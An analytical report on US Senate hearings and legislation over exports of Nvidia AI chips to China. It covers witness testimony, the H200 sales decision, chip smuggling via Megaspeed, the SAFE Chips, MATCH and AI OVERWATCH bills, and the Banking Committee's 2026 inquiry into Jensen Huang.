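James Mulvenon, an intelligence specialist at the consulting firm Pamir, wrote that the Chinese military was rebuilding its command systems around AI, including the systems that find and select targets. He wrote that it was already designing American chips into those systems because the American chips performed better and used less power than Chinese ones. His was the only written statement without figures on chips or computing power.

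Mulvenon was replying to industry leaders who had said that the Chinese military did not need American chips and would not dare to depend on them. He cited "authoritative open sources" without naming any, so his claim is hard to check from his statement alone. He wanted Washington to enforce its existing controls, work with other democracies, and make a national plan for American technology to dominate world markets.

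Mulvenon and Miller disagreed about the evidence on chip smuggling. Mulvenon took press reports as a sign that China's military could get the most advanced chips in "production level quantities". Miller saw no evidence of smuggling large enough to affect the balance between the United States and China. Both could be right, since an army needs far fewer chips for its command systems than a national AI industry needs for its data centres. If so, export controls can hold back China's AI companies but do little to keep chips from its military, which was the danger Mulvenon testified about.

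### From more chips to better AI

The gap in chip production is the best-supported part of the panel's case. Lutnick's and Miller's estimates measure slightly different things, but both put China far from parity.

An American lead in chips may not secure a lead in AI. Miller told the senators that Chinese engineers could build models "almost as good" as American ones. If a country with so few chips can do that, either chips matter less than the panel thought or China has other ways around the shortage. Chhabra emphasised distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one and so saves much of the original cost. Renting chips abroad is another way. Compute also limits how many people a company can serve, so a country short of chips could match the best models and still struggle to use them across its economy. That would give the United States a real advantage,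 though a smaller one than some of the rhetoric at the hearing implied.

### The case for selling

Nvidia's Jensen Huang had made the opposing argument at a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, where he called the export controls a failure. He said they had given Chinese companies the motivation and government support to develop faster, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent. Lutnick made a related argument on CNBC that July, saying the United States should sell China enough chips, though not its best ones, to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

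This dependence comes largely from software. Developers write and tune their programs for Nvidia's chips, and switching to Huawei's means redoing some of that work. If Nvidia leaves the market, Chinese developers have to switch, and Huawei gains the customers and the improvements they bring. Nvidia also loses revenue it could have spent on research.

President Trump announced on 8 December, six days after the hearing, that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. He criticised the earlier policy of making American companies produce "degraded" chips for China, according to California Insider. Some Republicans defended the decision as a way to keep China reliant on a powerful but second-tier chip that it could not make itself, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Senator Mark Warner attacked the decision but agreed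 with Nvidia that the contest would depend on whose technology the world adopted (*Warner’s Statement on Trump’s Greenlighting of Nvidia H200 Chips to China*, Senator Mark Warner's office, 2025).

Allen gave the fullest reply. He accepted that the controls made China want its own chip industry more, but said this did not mean China could build one. China came to dominate solar panels and electric cars without any American export controls to provoke it. In 2019, when no significant controls applied to the memory-chip maker YMTC, the company assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology from its supply chain because it feared future controls. A promise to keep selling would therefore not have reassured Beijing, and Chinese engineers could take apart whatever they bought.

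To illustrate this, he said that if Washington offered China unlimited nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and go on subsidising its own shipyards. The analogy is imperfect because developers build software for Nvidia's chips, which has no equivalent with submarines, and Nvidia was counting on those developers' habits.

Another objection was that China could build supercomputers for the most powerful AI systems even with second-tier chips. A former White House and Commerce Department official told the Financial Times that unrestricted H200 sales would let China do so at only "a moderately higher cost" than with Blackwell chips, Responsible Statecraft reported.

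Much of the disagreement is about timing. Controls deny China chips now but may give it a stronger chip industry later. Chhabra expected "powerful AI" before the end of Trump's term and called the next two or three years a critical window. If so, even a short delay matters a great deal. Miller doubted there would be a sudden leap and expected AI to change the economy over many years. If so, the eventual size of China's chip industry matters more, which strengthens Nvidia's argument. Miller still opposed large-scale sales because the American lead was strongest in chips.

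### The forecasts a year later

Beijing's first response to the H200 offer fitted what Allen and Mulvenon had predicted. It summoned Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many they wanted, and reportedly considered limiting the chip's use to reduce reliance on American hardware, according to Asianet Newsable. That suggests Beijing did not want to stay dependent. But the companies did want the chips, and if Beijing restricted them, the sales would help Chinese AI less than the panel feared.

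Miller's judgement on smuggling now looks less accurate. On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips", but maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Huang did not give senators a clear answer on how many chips the company had received (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*), and the number that reached China is still unknown.

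At Allen's prices, $2 billion buys between 33,000 and 80,000 chips. That is 17 to 40 percent of the 200,000 that Lutnick said China could make in a year, and Nvidia's chips are better. If most of Megaspeed's purchases went to China, this one buyer noticeably increased the supply there. If most stayed in data centres elsewhere in Asia, Chinese companies may still have rented them, a practice the administration restricted in November 2026. Miller's forecast for Chinese chip production runs through 2027, so it is too early to tell whether it is correct.

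### The missing witness

The witness list on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee page shows who appeared, but not whether the subcommittee had invited Nvidia. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was in Washington the next day, when he met Trump and, separately, Republican members of the Banking Committee in private, according to Fortune (2025). Brown's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race* quotes Elizabeth Warren, that committee's senior Democrat, complaining that he would rather "lobby Republicans in secret" than explain himself. In June 2026, he declined an invitation to testify before the Banking Committee and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters instead, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. A panel can therefore be one-sided partly because the absent party chose not to appear.

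The subcommittee heard the case for selling chips mainly from opponents of the sales. Allen summarised the critics' argument in two sentences before answering it, and Mulvenon rebutted "Western industry leaders" who were not there to respond. No one from Nvidia testified, so the company did not have to show how many Chinese developers would stay with its software or how quickly it expected Huawei to catch up. The only company on the panel had competitors that wanted the chips. The witnesses' concessions, such as Allen's on Chinese motivation and Miller's on Chinese models, therefore deserve more weight than their agreement on H200 sales.

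## Bills and government decisions after the hearings

The hearing of 2 December 2025 has the best-documented aftermath. Two days later, Ricketts and Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which they had announced at the hearing. On 8 December, President Trump took the opposite course and approved sales of Nvidia's H200. A year later, another Ricketts bill was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill.

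A hearing may not have influenced a bill that followed it. Good evidence of influence would be that senators changed a provision after questioning the witnesses, or that a sponsor credited the testimony. Without either, the dates can still rule out some explanations.

### The SAFE Chips Act

On 4 December 2025, Republicans Ricketts, Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and Democrats Coons, Shaheen and Andy Kim introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025), would take away much of the Commerce Department's discretion over licences by making the commerce secretary require a licence for any advanced data-centre chip going to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and then refuse every application.

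A chip counts as advanced under the bill if it passes any of several thresholds for processing power or data transfer speed. One threshold is a memory bandwidth of 4,100 gigabytes per second, the rate at which the chip can exchange data with its own memory. By Nvidia's published specifications, the H20 reaches about 4,000 and the H200 about 4,800, so the bill would have allowed sales of the H20 but blocked the H200.

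*Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025) summarizes the bill as a ban lasting at least 30 months. The bill itself sets no end date for the ban but fixes the thresholds for 30 months. After that, the secretary could change them with majority approval from the End-User Review Committee, a panel of government departments, and would have to brief the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee 30 days ahead. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee would get no briefing, although the bill's two lead sponsors ran its East Asia subcommittee.

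The sponsors presented the bill as writing Trump's existing limits into law, but it went further in at least one respect because it also covered Chinese-owned companies outside China. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Banking Committee, Feith (2026) described an apparent gap in the rules that had let Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The bill would have closed that gap, but it would not have stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in foreign data centres, since it dealt only with moving the chips.

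On 4 December Cotton said that the bill would "codify current administration policy". Trump announced the H200 decision four days later, after which the bill would have reversed administration policy. Senior Democrats, including Shaheen and Coons, objected to the decision the same day. Republicans Jim Banks and Dan Sullivan and Democrats Tim Kaine and Elizabeth Warren later became cosponsors of the bill, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50.

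The bill had ten sponsors from both parties. The Senate sent it to the Banking Committee the day it was introduced, and it had gone no further by June 2026. It was also not one of the three chip bills that congressional leaders chose for the defence bill that December.

The hearing almost certainly publicised the SAFE Chips Act rather than prompting it. Six senators would have struggled to agree on its detailed technical limits from scratch in two days, and the sponsors were already announcing the bill during the hearing. Their statement on 4 December does not mention the hearing. The hearing merely preceded Trump's H200 decision, which went against all four witnesses.

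### Chip policy from April 2025 to December 2026

The H200 decision was one of several changes of direction. Feith, who works at the Hudson Institute think tank and supports stricter controls, described most of the earlier changes in his June 2026 testimony.

- **April 2025:** The administration blocked exports of the H20.
- **May 2025:** It stopped enforcing Biden's AI Diffusion Rule without formally replacing it. That rule had absorbed the earlier limits on sales to Chinese companies outside China, which is how the gap for subsidiaries appeared.
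- **July 2025:** It allowed H20 exports again. In the same month, the White House's AI Action Plan called for denying advanced compute to adversaries and for pressing allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment.
- **Later in 2025:** The Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half-owned by a listed firm. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate.
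- **8 December 2025:** Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.
- **Early 2026:** The Commerce Department set fairly strict licensing conditions for the H200. None had reached China by April.
- **May 2026:** The administration granted H200 licences. On 31 May the Commerce Department stated that sales of Blackwell-class chips to Chinese companies in other countries also needed a licence.
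- **November 2026:** The administration restricted Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips abroad.

The large H200 sales that the witnesses had warned about did not happen. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). By December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s in China.

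American restraint explains only part of this. Feith thought that Beijing might be pushing Chinese companies towards Huawei, or that buyers might be waiting for Blackwell chips or already getting better ones through smuggling and rental. He cited an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. The estimate ranged from 290,000 to 1.6 million, but even at the low end, legal H200 sales would be only part of the problem.

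### The MATCH Act

Ricketts and Kim announced their bill on chipmaking equipment on 2 April 2026 and introduced it on 13 April. Risch, the Foreign Relations chairman, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, were the other original sponsors. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, led the House version, according to the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026). Coons, Shaheen and four others had joined the Senate bill by June, according to Quiver Quantitative's *S. 4281*. The Senate bill also went to the Banking Committee.

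The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would set a deadline for diplomacy on the gap in allies' rules that Ricketts raised with Rubio in June 2026.

The Commerce and State departments would start talks with allied governments as soon as the bill became law. Within 60 days they would list the equipment that China and other "countries of concern" could not make themselves. A machine would stay off the list if those countries could already make one as good as the market leader's, and enough of them to meet 75 percent of their demand. Some tools would be listed regardless, including the deep ultraviolet immersion machines that print fine circuit patterns.

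After 150 days, the two departments would have to certify for each ally either that it had adopted controls equivalent to the American ones, or that talks had failed and further delay would harm national security. If talks had failed, the Commerce Department would apply American controls directly to that country's equipment, on the legal basis that the machines contain American parts or depend on American software and technology. An ally that later adopted matching controls could get the American ones lifted.

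The departments could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the defence and energy secretaries agreed. American controls on an ally's equipment would begin only after the departments certified that diplomacy had failed, so an administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel with the Netherlands could delay them by withholding the certification. Doing so past the deadline would break the law, but the bill sets no penalty.

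Unlike the SAFE Chips Act, the bill gives the Foreign Relations Committee a formal role. The departments would have to brief the committee on the talks within 90 days and report to it every year, alongside the Banking Committee.

The December 2025 hearing is more likely to have influenced this bill. As introduced, the MATCH Act closely matched Chhabra's request on allied equipment controls, and Ricketts had four months to use the advice. But the White House had already called for allied alignment in July 2025, and Ricketts could have taken the idea from there or from many other advocates of controls. The testimony may have helped shape the bill, but nothing in the text or the sponsors' announcement links them. The hearing with Rubio came seven weeks after the bill's introduction, so it could only have publicised it.

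### Into the defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century. Senators try to attach other bills to it because it is likely to become law. In July 2026 they began moving three export-control measures into it, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

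The three bills were the MATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Chip Security Act was Cotton's bill to track the location of exported chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a similar bill by 42 votes to 0 in March. That committee's chairman, Brian Mast, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House in December 2025, and Banks championed it in the Senate.

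Like the SAFE Chips Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict chip sales to China, but its ban would cover only more powerful chips. It would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The administration could still approve H200 sales unless Congress blocked them, whereas the SAFE Chips Act would have forbidden them.

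Industry groups opposed the package. One coalition, which included chip sellers and AI model developers, argued that location tracking would make foreign buyers distrust American products. The Dutch government objected to the MATCH Act on behalf of ASML, which makes the immersion machines. Roll Call noted that Anthropic was an exception to the industry's lobbying, consistent with Chhabra's request to the subcommittee.

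The defence bill then stalled until after the November elections. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act. The original bill called for refusing licences to service restricted machines at certain Chinese factories, but the negotiated version would let companies such as ASML ask for permission. As of 4 December, none of the three bills had become law, and the leaders had not released the final defence bill.

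In 2025, Nvidia lobbied successfully, with White House support, to remove another Banks chip bill from the defence package. The situation had changed by 2026, partly because of the scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, the Singapore chip buyer. In late November, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described growing Republican support for controls, possibly enough to override a veto.

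The scandal broke in November, after senators had started adding the measures to the defence bill in July, so it can help explain why Scott changed his position but not why the package existed. Earlier events had given senators reasons to act, including a federal indictment in March that alleged a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. The Foreign Relations hearings were at most one influence among several.

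### The Banking Committee's inquiry

In mid-November, Scott asked Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify publicly, according to ABC News' *House and Senate Republicans call on Howard Lutnick, Jensen Huang to testify* (2026). Huang appeared before the Banking Committee on 3 December. Senators asked him about smuggling, Megaspeed's purchases and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Some officials suspected that executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes.

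Senators from both parties were hostile to Huang. Scott told him that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter. Warren said the main questions were how Huang had put national security at risk for profit and "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Mollman and Feldman reported that Ricketts, who sits on both the Banking and Foreign Relations committees, questioned Huang's credibility and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board members.

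In the most serious new allegation, Kim said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified the day before about having direct access to shape export-control rules before the Commerce Department issued them. According to Kim, Teter had also shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. If that account is right, Chinese buyers could have prepared for new restrictions before they took effect.

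Lutnick agreed to testify publicly on 17 December, after repeated negotiations with Scott. The committee still voted on 3 December to let Scott issue a subpoena without another vote if Lutnick failed to appear, according to *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026). Senators are likely to ask about reports that Lutnick delayed action against Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said publicly that other departments agreed on blacklisting the company but that the decision lay with Commerce.

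Scott's approval of the chip bills came shortly before the hearing with Huang began, so Huang's answers cannot have caused it. There is also no sign that the Foreign Relations hearing a year earlier led to the inquiry, which followed the November reports about Nvidia.

Touchberry (2026) reported in *Rubio, Bessent, Nvidia board in crosshairs after Huang testimony* that after Huang's appearance, Rubio and Bessent also faced pressure to testify. The article's summary mentions testimony before "the Senate" without naming a committee. Secretaries of state usually testify before the Foreign Relations Committee, but the Banking Committee was running the Nvidia inquiry.
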